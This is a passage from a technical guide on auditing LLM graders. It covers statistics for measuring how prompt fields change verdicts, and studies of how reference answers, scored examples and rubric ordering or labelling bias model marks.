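| Mean absolute deviation | Average size of the change in each answer's mark, ignoring direction | The direction, and whether many answers moved a little or a few moved a lot |
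| Standardised difference | Net shift in the average mark, divided by the typical spread of marks | Changes that cancel out, and the size of the shift in actual marks |

A common version of the standardised difference is Cohen's *d*. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the average marks without and with the field, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the standard deviations, then

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √[(*s*₀² + *s*₁²) / 2].

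An example with four answers shows how these measures differ. Without the field, the answers get 2, 3, 4 and 5, and with it they get 3, 2, 5 and 4. Every mark changes by one point, so the mean absolute deviation is 1. The increases and decreases cancel out, so the net shift and the standardised difference are zero. The flip rate is also zero because no answer crosses the pass mark of 4. However, the first two answers have swapped order, as have the last two, which would matter a great deal if the marks were used to rank answers.

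The standardised difference depends on how much the marks vary, so it can rank effects differently from the change in the marks themselves. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' paper, one grader's average fell by 0.71 points on a five-point range, a standardised difference of 0.44. Another grader's average fell by only 0.25 points, but the standardised difference was larger, at 0.71, because that grader's marks varied less.

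The flip rate has the opposite weakness, since it can be large when the underlying scores barely move. Xie and Alanwar use a simple statistical model in which the grader scores each answer on a continuous scale and passes every answer above a threshold, so a small change in score can flip the verdict on an answer close to the threshold. If half the answers pass, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variation in scores flips 4.5% of the verdicts, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%.

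Accuracy against human labels is a poor replacement for any of these measures, because it can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose the grader is wrong on 20% of pass-or-fail verdicts with the field and on 20% without it. No verdicts have flipped if the mistakes fall on the same answers both times, but 40% have flipped if they fall on entirely different answers. In general, the flip rate is the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of answers that the grader gets wrong both times.

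### A worked example

An auditor grades 400 answers without a field and then with it.

| | Pass with the field | Fail with the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass without it** | 204 | 36 |
| **Fail without it** | 12 | 148 |

The verdict changes for 48 answers, a flip rate of 12%. The number of passes falls from 240 to 216, or from 60% to 54%, so the net shift is −6 points. For paired verdicts like these, with flip rate *F* and net shift *N* written as fractions, the standard error of the net shift is

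√[(*F* − *N*²) / *n*] = √[(0.12 − 0.0036) / 400] = 0.017,

or 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −9.3 to −2.7 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

A split ballot would have been less informative. If the auditor had used the same 800 calls on 800 different answers, half with the field and half without, and found the same pass rates, the interval would have run from about −12.8 to +0.8 points. The auditor then couldn't have ruled out that the field has no effect.

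Suppose that rewording the instruction, without adding the field, flips 5% of the verdicts on these answers. Adding the field then flips 7 percentage points more than rewording does. The interval around this excess is widest if no answer flips in both comparisons, and even then it runs from about 3 to 11 points. That would be above the 2-point threshold that Xie and Alanwar set.

The auditor should compare the 6-point fall in the pass rate with the net shift in the baseline. The 5% shouldn't be subtracted from the fall, because the 5% counts changes in both directions and the fall is a net change. If the rewording moved 11 answers from pass to fail and 9 from fail to pass, the baseline's net shift would be only −0.5 points.

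These numbers show that the field influences the grader, but some of the 36 new fails may be corrections. An expert can check by marking the 48 changed answers without seeing the field or the verdicts, which takes far less work than marking all 400. To measure the net shift to within 2 points, the auditor would need about 1,100 answers.

### Counting texts instead of calls

The interval in the example assumes 400 separate answers. Grading 20 answers 20 times each would also produce 400 pairs of verdicts, but it would provide much less evidence about how the field affects verdicts on answers in general.

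Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls and got 185,271 usable scores, but all of them were for the same 20 texts. To calculate their intervals, they drew texts at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average effect for each of 10,000 draws. The width of the interval reflects how much the effect varies from text to text.

The reason is clear from the formula for the standard error. Let *J* be the number of texts and *K* the number of paired calls for each one. Let *σ*ₜ be the standard deviation of the true effect between texts, and *σ*ₙ the noise in a single pair of calls. The standard error of the average effect is

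√[*σ*ₜ²/*J* + *σ*ₙ²/(*JK*)].

Making more calls per text shrinks only the second term. If *σ*ₜ is 0.4 marks and *σ*ₙ is 0.6, then 20 texts with 10 pairs of calls each give a standard error of 0.099. Raising the number of pairs to 100 per text reduces it only to 0.090. Using 200 texts with one pair each gives 0.051, with a tenth as many calls. An analyst who treated the 2,000 pairs from 20 texts as independent would report a standard error of 0.016, less than a fifth of the correct 0.090.

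The same applies to other groupings. Answers from twenty systems to one question have something in common, as do answers that the grader saw in one prompt, so the auditor should resample whole questions or whole prompts.

### Separating the effects with a regression

Simple comparisons become awkward when an evaluation has several graders and systems, or when some graders don't mark every answer. A regression can estimate all the effects together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a family of regressions for doing this.

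They treat each mark as a reading from a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide the scale into the marks that the grader can give, and the regression estimates where they lie. This avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The position of an answer on the scale is the sum of separate effects for the grader, the system that wrote the answer and the question. An auditor can add the context:

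position = average + grader + system + question + context + (context × system).

The grader effect measures severity, the grader's general tendency to mark low or high. The context effect measures how far the field shifts all the systems' scores together. The last term, an interaction, measures whether the field shifts one system's scores more than another's, which can distort a ranking. A similar term for context and question would show whether the field affects scores only on certain questions.

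Dubois and colleagues illustrate the benefit with simulated marks. The human and model graders agree so poorly that the usual agreement statistic is below zero. Much of this disagreement comes from a consistent difference in severity rather than noise. The regression shows that the model graders are stricter, and adjusting for each grader's severity raises agreement substantially.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a close relative from psychological testing, the many-facet Rasch model, for summaries that graders score on several criteria. The logarithm of the odds of getting a mark of *c* + 1 instead of *c* is

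*θ* − *ρ* − *δ* − *τ*,

where *θ* is the quality of the summary, *ρ* the severity of the grader, *δ* the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion, and *τ* the difficulty of the step from *c* to *c* + 1. Here too, a change in severity is separate from a change in the quality of the summaries.

Regression can't separate the effects of two factors that always occur together. If only the older system's answers carry earlier scores, the auditor can't tell the effect of those scores from the effect of that system's quality. The auditor has to create the missing combinations by removing the scores from some of the older system's answers or adding scores to the newer system's answers.

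Dubois and colleagues also suggest setting a range of effects that are too small to matter. A conventional range is from -0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds, the unit these models use for effects. That may be too wide for comparing systems, since a fall of 0.18 would lower a 60% pass rate by more than 4 percentage points.

Regressions on real data suggest that an auditor can't assume one grader's results apply to another. Reiter and colleagues found that the same change in task design raised some models' labels and lowered others'. The effect on human annotators didn't predict the effect on models either. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that humans called offensive by 6 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7.

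The results also depend on which changes the researchers try. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided up the variation in scores for 141 safety questions. Differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of it, differences in how those graders treated particular questions for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Reiter and colleagues, by contrast, kept the wording fixed and found that the structure of the task had large effects. A grader's scores may stay the same when an instruction is reworded but change when the prompt includes an old score or another system's answer, so each field on the list needs its own test.

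## Reference answers and scored examples

The reference answer is a good field to test first because its purpose is to change the marks a grader gives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including a reference answer for factual tasks where the grader may lack reliable knowledge.

A grader may rely too much on the reference answer and mark down valid answers that differ from it, or rely too little on it and grade from its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference. Ordinary test questions rarely expose either failure, because the reference, the grader's knowledge and the truth usually agree.

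### What a correct reference changes

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions, first without the official solution and then with it. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote all the answers, and three people also marked them for comparison. With the solution, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%.

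The improvement came from grading flawed answers more accurately. On the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, the error was 7.9% without the solution and 8.4% with it. These figures imply that the error on the other answers fell from about 19% to 8%.

Without the solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. One of these answers calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out the pressure of the air above the water. With the solution, only two such cases remained. The opposite mistake, in which all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers gave full marks, rose from 9 cases to 12. Some of these answers differed from the solution only by rounding, such as 9.361 yards instead of 9.4.

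A rise of three cases could easily be chance. The prompt that supplied the solution also told the graders to be strict about what earned credit, so the solution wasn't the only change. The human markers had the same reference answers, so some of the closer agreement may come from shared information rather than better judgment of the physics.

### Valid answers that the reference omits

*Judging the Judges* (2024) gives its human annotators the usual rule for marking against references, which is that an answer is correct if it means the same as one of them. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" fails, while "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. This rule works only if the references include every correct answer. The password reference in the cybersecurity test, for example, leaves out scrypt.

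Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often such omissions matter. They used EVOUNA, which contains five older systems' answers to general knowledge questions and labels each answer by whether it agrees with the references. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references. From this, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

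These gaps also cause errors in model grading. On Feng and colleagues' development set of 624 answers, a grader given only the references wrongly failed 66 answers and wrongly passed 5. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

The proposed fix gives the grader a second source of facts. A model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. The grader accepts any answer that matches a reference. Otherwise, it checks the answer against the note and uses its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter. Because the searches don't depend on the answer, the answer can't influence the evidence, and every system's answer to a question is graded with the same note.

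On new answers scored from 0 to 1, correct answers fell short of a perfect score by an average of 0.082 with this method, compared with 0.198 with a pass-or-fail grader that saw only the references. The average score of wrong answers also rose, from 0.027 to 0.073. This tradeoff is worthwhile if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but perhaps not if a false pass could let an unsafe system through.

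Gaps in a reference list can also show up in the results. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of three graders from different companies, but the vote can't correct for answers missing from the list all three share. Its developers noticed missing answers because many models kept giving the same valid synonym. An auditor can easily do the same check by collecting the failed answers that several systems share.

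### A reference with a score attached

Some prompts present the reference as an example of a particular score. When Li and colleagues added a reference labelled 5, the top mark, to a prompt that had no reference, between 35% and 49% of scores changed across five graders and two datasets. About 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed on each dataset, by an average of 1.2 points on one and 1.6 on the other. Reordering or relabelling the score levels changed only 16–25% of GPT-4o's scores on the same data.

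The baseline grader had no reference, so some of these flips may be corrections. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK without a reference, and 0.60 and 0.63 with a reference labelled 5. The second pair of figures comes from a majority vote over three runs, so voting may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues also compared references with different labels against human scores, and the reference labelled 5 consistently gave some of the most accurate results.

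References labelled with scores from 1 to 4 had a less welcome assimilation effect, in which DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give other answers a score close to the one on the reference.

The number and the text changed together, so the experiment can't show which one the graders followed. The references labelled 5 came with the datasets, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones to fit the description of each score. Showing graders the same text labelled once as a 2 and once as a 4 would test the effect of the number alone.

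Two other datasets in the study had no human scores, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1's scores as the "gold" standard. The prompt that produced those scores included a reference labelled 5. Agreement with them can't show that such a reference improves grading, because treating them as the standard already assumes that it does. The correlations with human scores don't have this problem.

### When the reference contradicts the grader

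In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave graders false references for factual questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference in one of two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a mistake a person might make, such as saying Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

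Each question also had two answers, one stating the original reference and one stating the false replacement. Combining two references with two answers gives four pairings. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as right if the grader passed an answer that matched the reference in the prompt, or failed one that didn't, whatever the truth. For each kind of reference,

accuracy = ½ × (share of matching answers passed + share of non-matching answers failed).

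On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows results for eight of the thirteen graders, with a separate column for each of the two pairings that involve a swapped reference.

| Grader | Accuracy with original reference | Swapped reference: matching answer passed | Swapped reference: original answer failed |
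|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that graders fall back on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference. Further tests also suggest that this conflict plays a part. When the swapped reference was the grader's own mistaken answer to the question, accuracy hardly fell, so the graders could compare an answer with a false reference. Accuracy fell more when the swapped-in name was that of a famous person rather than an obscure one. It fell less for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to know firmly.

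But a grader that used only its own knowledge would have passed the original, true answer, which GPT-4o failed 85.5% of the time. GPT-4o also failed most answers that matched the false reference, so its 49.8% accuracy is close to what it would have got by failing every answer. It seems to have passed an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. The small Qwen3 reasoning model usually accepted an answer that agreed with either. It was only a few points more accurate than the ordinary version, but nearly all its mistakes were of the opposite kind.

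Lee and colleagues also argue that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. This holds for non-reasoning models. On questions that people had typed into Google, random swaps lowered accuracy by 28.9 points for Qwen3 30B and 23.7 points for the much smaller Qwen3 4B. Among the reasoning versions, though, the larger model lost 7.2 points and the smaller one lost 14.6. The gap was wider on SciQ, where the larger reasoning model lost 13.8 points and the smaller one lost 40.0.

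GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, with either kind of swap. It had written the plausible swaps itself, but it did nearly as well on the random ones, which it hadn't written. These results don't fit the claim that this weakness is fundamental to model graders. They suggest that size alone doesn't help, but that training a model to reason often does, especially if the model is larger. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so an auditor should test the grader actually in use.

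GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and asking it to reason before giving a verdict had mixed effects on SciQ. Its loss of accuracy grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had used facts from outside the reference. Directly instructing the model to use only the reference reduced the loss on random swaps to 34.1 points, which is still large.

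Plausible swaps are a better guide to ordinary evaluations than random ones, because errors in real datasets seldom look random. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1% with plausible swaps and 49.8% with random swaps.

The physics study appears to have found the opposite problem. Yeadon and colleagues corrupted the official solutions, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a value by ten. The error of the combined mark rose to 31.6% of the available marks, from 12.7% with no solution. The models still ranked the answers fairly well, and their marks had a correlation of 0.77 with human marks, compared with 0.85 without a solution. But they often gave correct answers few or no marks because the answers didn't match the false solution.

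The two studies' results are compatible, since graders in both failed true answers that disagreed with a false reference. Yeadon and colleagues count this as a mistake, because a marker should check the physics, while Lee and colleagues count it as correct, because a grader should follow the reference it is given.

Evaluators also have to choose whether the grader should defer to the reference. If a question asks who holds an office today, the grader's information may be out of date, so it should follow the reference. If the references come from a hurried or automated process, a grader that flags some of them as wrong is useful. In either case, it helps to have the grader record separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether it judges the answer to be true, as Feng and colleagues' form does. A person can then check the questions where the two entries disagree.

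### Scored examples that steady the scale

A reference answer responds to the same question as the answer being graded, while a scored example responds to a different question and shows the grader what kind of answer earns a particular score. Evaluators who add scored examples are deliberately anchoring the grader, hoping it will use the scale more consistently.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the use of a scored example on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct answer alone got the highest score. The scored example was an answer to another question, which the same model had scored in a single call.

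| Example in the prompt | Success with one call per answer | Success with the average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, the examples raised the success rate by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the benefit probably doesn't come from information about the subject.

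With eight calls, the examples made no clear difference. Averaging had already removed much of the noise they might have reduced. Eight calls cost 5.0 times as much as the baseline, and adding a poor example raised this to 5.6 times, so an evaluator who already averages several calls would pay about 12% more for no measurable gain.

This test could miss some benefits. All four answers to a question shared the same example, so an example that raised or lowered all their scores equally would not affect which one won, though it could still change an average score or a pass rate. The model had also scored the examples itself, so they could only reinforce the scale it already used, including any tendency to score too harshly.

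Yeadon and colleagues used human scores instead. They had the same five models mark 55 scripts, each made up of five short physics essays, and showed the models five other scripts with human marks ranging from poor to excellent. The examples raised the average mark from 53.6 out of 100 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3. The average error of the models' combined mark fell from 12.9 marks to 3.2.

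However, the ranking of the scripts didn't improve. The combined mark correlated with the human ranking at −0.04 without the examples and 0.03 with them, neither distinguishable from zero. The marks bunched together, with their standard deviation falling from 9.8 to 4.3, compared with 6.1 among the human markers. A grader can achieve a small average error by giving nearly everyone a typical mark.

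The human markers also disagreed about the ranking, with an average correlation of only 0.05 between pairs of markers. The models had little agreed order to recover, so the study doesn't show that scored examples damage a ranking, but it does show that they can make marks look right on average without helping the grader tell good work from bad. Tests of scored examples should measure the order of the answers as well as the size of the error.

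### References that the grader writes itself

When no reference exists, a grader can answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with eleven graders in *Do Before You Judge*. With ordinary prompts, the graders passed 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were right on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A grader that has already chosen an answer may be less likely to accept a plausible mistake.

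On MMLU Pro, the method improved grading once the grader could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Below that threshold, the grader's own answer is too often wrong, and it then marks correct answers wrong because they don't match its own. Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold will differ on other datasets.

Having the grader write its own reference answers also ties its marking more closely to its ability to answer the questions. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging someone else's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. Self-written references raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average. This makes it easier to choose a grader, since a model's test results better predict how well it marks. But it also concentrates the grader's mistakes on the questions it can't answer, which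 may be the ones that best separate strong systems.

A reference written by the grader itself adds no outside knowledge, and it can favour systems that make the same mistakes as the grader. The evaluator should generate one reference per question and store it, so that every system is graded against the same one.

### A two-by-two test of the reference

An auditor can adapt the four pairings from the swapped-reference study to any pipeline. For each sampled question, the auditor needs a correct reference, a plausible wrong one, a correct answer, and a wrong answer that matches the wrong reference. For the password question, the wrong reference might recommend encrypting the passwords and keeping the key on the same server. The grader then marks each answer against each reference, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

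| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reference** | Should pass. A fail suggests that the grader is too strict about wording or detail. | Should fail. A pass means that the grader misses errors even with the right answer in front of it. |
| **Wrong reference** | A fail means that the reference can make the grader reject the truth. A pass means that the grader doesn't insist on a match. | A pass means that the reference can make the grader accept an error. A fail means that the grader's own knowledge blocked it. |

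The two cells in the bottom row are most informative together:

| Right answer, wrong reference | Wrong answer, wrong reference | How the grader seems to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | It follows the reference |
| Pass | Fail | It follows its own knowledge |
| Fail | Fail | It requires both to agree with the answer |
| Pass | Pass | It accepts an answer if either agrees |

Real graders are mixtures of these types, and two differences between pass rates summarise the mixture. Let *P* be the pass rate in each cell, with the reference named first. The effect of matching the reference is

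*M* = ½ × [*P*(right, right) + *P*(wrong, wrong) − *P*(right, wrong) − *P*(wrong, right)],

and the effect of being true is

*T* = ½ × [*P*(right, right) + *P*(wrong, right) − *P*(right, wrong) − *P*(wrong, wrong)].

A grader that always follows the reference has *M* = 1 and *T* = 0, and one that uses only its own accurate knowledge has *M* = 0 and *T* = 1. For random swaps on SciQ, GPT-5's results give *M* = 0.93 and *T* = 0.02, Qwen2.5 72B's give *M* = 0.28 and *T* = 0.57, and GPT-4o's give just under 0.5 for both. A grader that accepts answers matching either the reference or its own knowledge would score 0.5 on both measures, as would one that requires answers to match both, so the auditor needs the separate cells to tell them apart.

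The sample should include both questions that the grader can answer unaided and questions that it can't, because a grader with no knowledge of a subject can do little but follow the reference. It should also include a fifth case, a valid answer that differs from the correct reference, such as the one recommending scrypt. The four main cells can't show whether a grader rejects such answers, because their correct answers always match the correct reference.

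The problem in the bottom row affects only questions whose reference answers are wrong. If 3% of references are wrong and the grader always follows them, a perfect system loses 3 points. Missing alternatives can affect any question with more than one good answer, and in EVOUNA they caused many more wrong labels than false matches did. An auditor with time for only one check should therefore check for the fifth case.

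## Rubrics: score levels, labels and criteria

A rubric with five score levels works like a multiple-choice question, because the grader reads five descriptions and picks the one that best fits the answer. If graders behaved like people reading a survey question, they would tend to favour the early options, which are the low scores in a rubric that runs from 1 to 5.

### Telling a favourite position from a favourite score

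Counting a grader's choices can't reveal such a preference. A grader that gives mostly 4s picks the fourth line of the rubric most of the time, but perhaps most of the answers deserve a 4. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, get around this by grading each answer ten times, with the levels in ten different orders:

| Rotations of the ascending list | Rotations of the descending list |
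|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

Each score appears twice in each position across the ten runs, which is why the method is called balanced permutation. A grader that goes only by the descriptions will pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives. For example, if it gives an answer a 4 in all ten runs, it picks each of the five lines twice.

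Xu and colleagues tested six open models on four datasets. The table shows how often each grader picked the first and last lines on the two datasets with human scores, SummEval (summaries of news articles) and HANNA (short stories).

| Grader | SummEval: first line | SummEval: last line | HANNA: first line | HANNA: last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
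| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Only GPT-OSS-20B clearly favoured earlier lines, as people reading a list tend to do. Gemma 3 27B strongly favoured later ones. It picked the last line for 31.4% of the summaries, so the position of the descriptions must have influenced at least 11.4% of its choices. Each model's preference mostly kept the same direction across datasets, although Gemma 3 12B favoured the first line on a set of chat questions.

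A conventional rubric lists scores from lowest to highest, so a preference for the last line should raise marks and a preference for the first line should lower them. An evaluator who replaced GPT-OSS-20B with Gemma 3 27B might see marks go up for this reason alone.

To measure the strength of the preference, Xu and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of score level *ℓ*, placed in position *s*, for answer *i* is

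*γ*(*i*, *ℓ*) + *β*(*ℓ*) + *α*(*s*).

Here *γ* is how well the description fits the answer, *β* is the grader's general tendency to choose that score, and *α* is its tendency to choose that position. The standard deviation of *α* across positions averaged 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B. Moving a description to a position with *α* one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 1.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.1 for Gemma.

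These figures may overstate the problem in ordinary rubrics. In eight of the ten orderings, 5 is next to 1, and few evaluators would write a rubric like that. Graders may rely more on position when the list makes less sense.

Changing the number of levels didn't remove the preference. For five of the six graders, it was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma 3 27B picked its favoured position about 59% of the time on average, where 50% would show no preference. The two-level rubrics used descriptions taken from a longer scale, so graders may have had to choose between two descriptions that both fit poorly, and a purpose-written pass-or-fail question might reduce the preference.

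Instructions helped little. Telling the graders to ignore the order of the options reduced the spread of *α* by 1%, and asking them to check the levels step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list increased the spread by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by 34%. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, made no difference, and more reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

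### How many orderings are worth running

Averaging marks over several orderings cancels much of the preference, because the favoured line holds a different score each time. Xu and colleagues measured how the correlation with human scores grew as they added orderings. For the graders that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Random orderings did roughly as well as balanced ones, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Three random orderings are therefore a reasonable starting point, and using more than five is rarely worth the extra grading.

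Ten balanced orderings clearly raised the correlation over ten runs of the standard order in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never clearly lowered it, though not every grader benefited. The largest rise was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval.

GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference to cancel but still gained 0.018 on SummEval, so part of the gain probably comes from averaging over different prompts of any kind. The graders ran at temperature 0, so repeating one prompt gave nearly the same marks, and ten repeats of the standard order captured only 8% of the gain. Comparing ten orderings with ten harmless rewordings would show how much of the gain comes from the order.

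Correlation is also an incomplete test because it can't detect a shift that changes every score equally. Reordering the score levels often changed which answer ranked first, even for graders with little overall preference.

### Reversed lists, letters and Roman numerals

Most evaluators never shuffle a rubric, but they do choose whether to list the best or the worst level first and whether to label the levels with numbers or letters. Li and colleagues tested these choices with five graders. The table shows the share of scores that changed when they altered a standard 1-to-5 rubric used to grade BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores. The last two columns show the rank correlation with the human scores.

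| Grader | List reversed | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Correlation, standard list | Correlation, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 18% | 17% | 0.567 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 0.534 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 25% | 29% | 0.542 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 31% | 33% | 0.509 | 0.522 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 25% | 22% | 0.507 | 0.538 |

Across the four datasets, reversing the list changed 20–46% of scores, using letters changed 18–37%, and using Roman numerals changed 16–52%. The average change was usually between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so most of the scores that changed moved by one level.

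It is hard to tell how much of this is noise, because Li and colleagues didn't report how many scores change when the same prompt runs twice. They set the temperature to 0, but that doesn't guarantee identical output. A later audit of other graders, using the same dataset and temperature, found that repeating the exact prompt changed 3% of Gemma 4 31B's scores and 19% of GPT-5 mini's. A figure of 17% for Roman numerals could therefore reflect a real effect in one grader but almost entirely noise in another.

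The changes did little harm to accuracy. Reversing the list altered nearly half of Qwen3 8B's scores on BiGGen Bench but slightly improved their agreement with human scores. Across two datasets and five graders, scores given with the reversed list agreed better with human scores in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.032.

Li and colleagues recommend deliberately departing from convention, for instance by listing the best level first or labeling levels with letters. The evidence for this is weak because the gains are small and reported without confidence intervals, and the choice of label that helped one grader often hurt another. For example, letter labels improved DeepSeek-V3's agreement with human scores on both datasets but lowered GPT-4o's on BiGGen Bench.

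They also advise against random orders, which lowered agreement with people in seven of ten comparisons. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, who averaged each answer's scores over several random orders. A single random order adds an arbitrary preference to each score, and averaging removes most of it.

### When 1 means excellent

Reversing the list doesn't change what each number means, since 5 is still the best score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the meanings instead, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted each reversed score *s* back to the usual scale as 6 − *s*. A grader that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score as before, while one that tends to answer 4 regardless of the descriptions will appear to change its rating from 4 to 2.

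They also ran the standard rubric twice to see how often each grader agreed with itself. Their measure of bias is the difference:

deficit = agreement between two standard runs − agreement between a standard run and a converted reversed run.

The table gives results for six of their seven graders on SummEval.

| Grader | Two standard runs agree | Standard and reversed runs agree | Deficit, in points |
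|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Reversal accounts for far more of Gemma 4 31B's disagreement than of GPT-5.4's, because Gemma almost never changes a score without a reason, even though the two models look equally robust in the third column. The deficit exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 pairings of seven graders with five benchmarks.

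The baseline here is an exact repeat rather than a trivial edit, so ordinary sensitivity to wording may fully explain deficits of 3 or 4 points, though it is less likely to fully explain deficits of 17 or 25 points.

A different problem affects what the deficit means. If the rubric still lists the numbers from 1 to 5, then giving them the opposite meanings also moves the best description from the last line to the first. A grader that favours the last line and a grader that favours the number 5 would both fail the test. An auditor can tell them apart with four versions of the rubric:

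| First line | Last line | Marks if the grader favours the last line | Marks if the grader favours the number 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = poor | 5 = excellent | Higher | Higher |
| 5 = excellent | 1 = poor | Lower | Higher |
| 1 = excellent | 5 = poor | Lower | Lower |
| 5 = poor | 1 = excellent | Higher | Lower |

The size of the deficit also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven graders had their smallest deficit when judging consistency, which means checking a summary against its source article. They had their largest when judging coherence or relevance, which require more of an overall impression. This resembles the survey finding that context has more influence on unclear questions. Kim and colleagues treat the idea that less clear criteria produce larger deficits as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected criteria on BiGGen Bench despite having fairly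 explicit rules.

Their remedy is to grade each answer once in each direction and average the converted scores. Agreement with human scores rose in 13 of 14 cases. On three benchmarks where the scores decide which of two answers is better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, clearly so in nine. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to direction, because averaging two scores produces half-points, which break ties. The method doubles the number of gradings, so it makes most sense for a grader that has shown a large deficit.

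### Rewording the rubric

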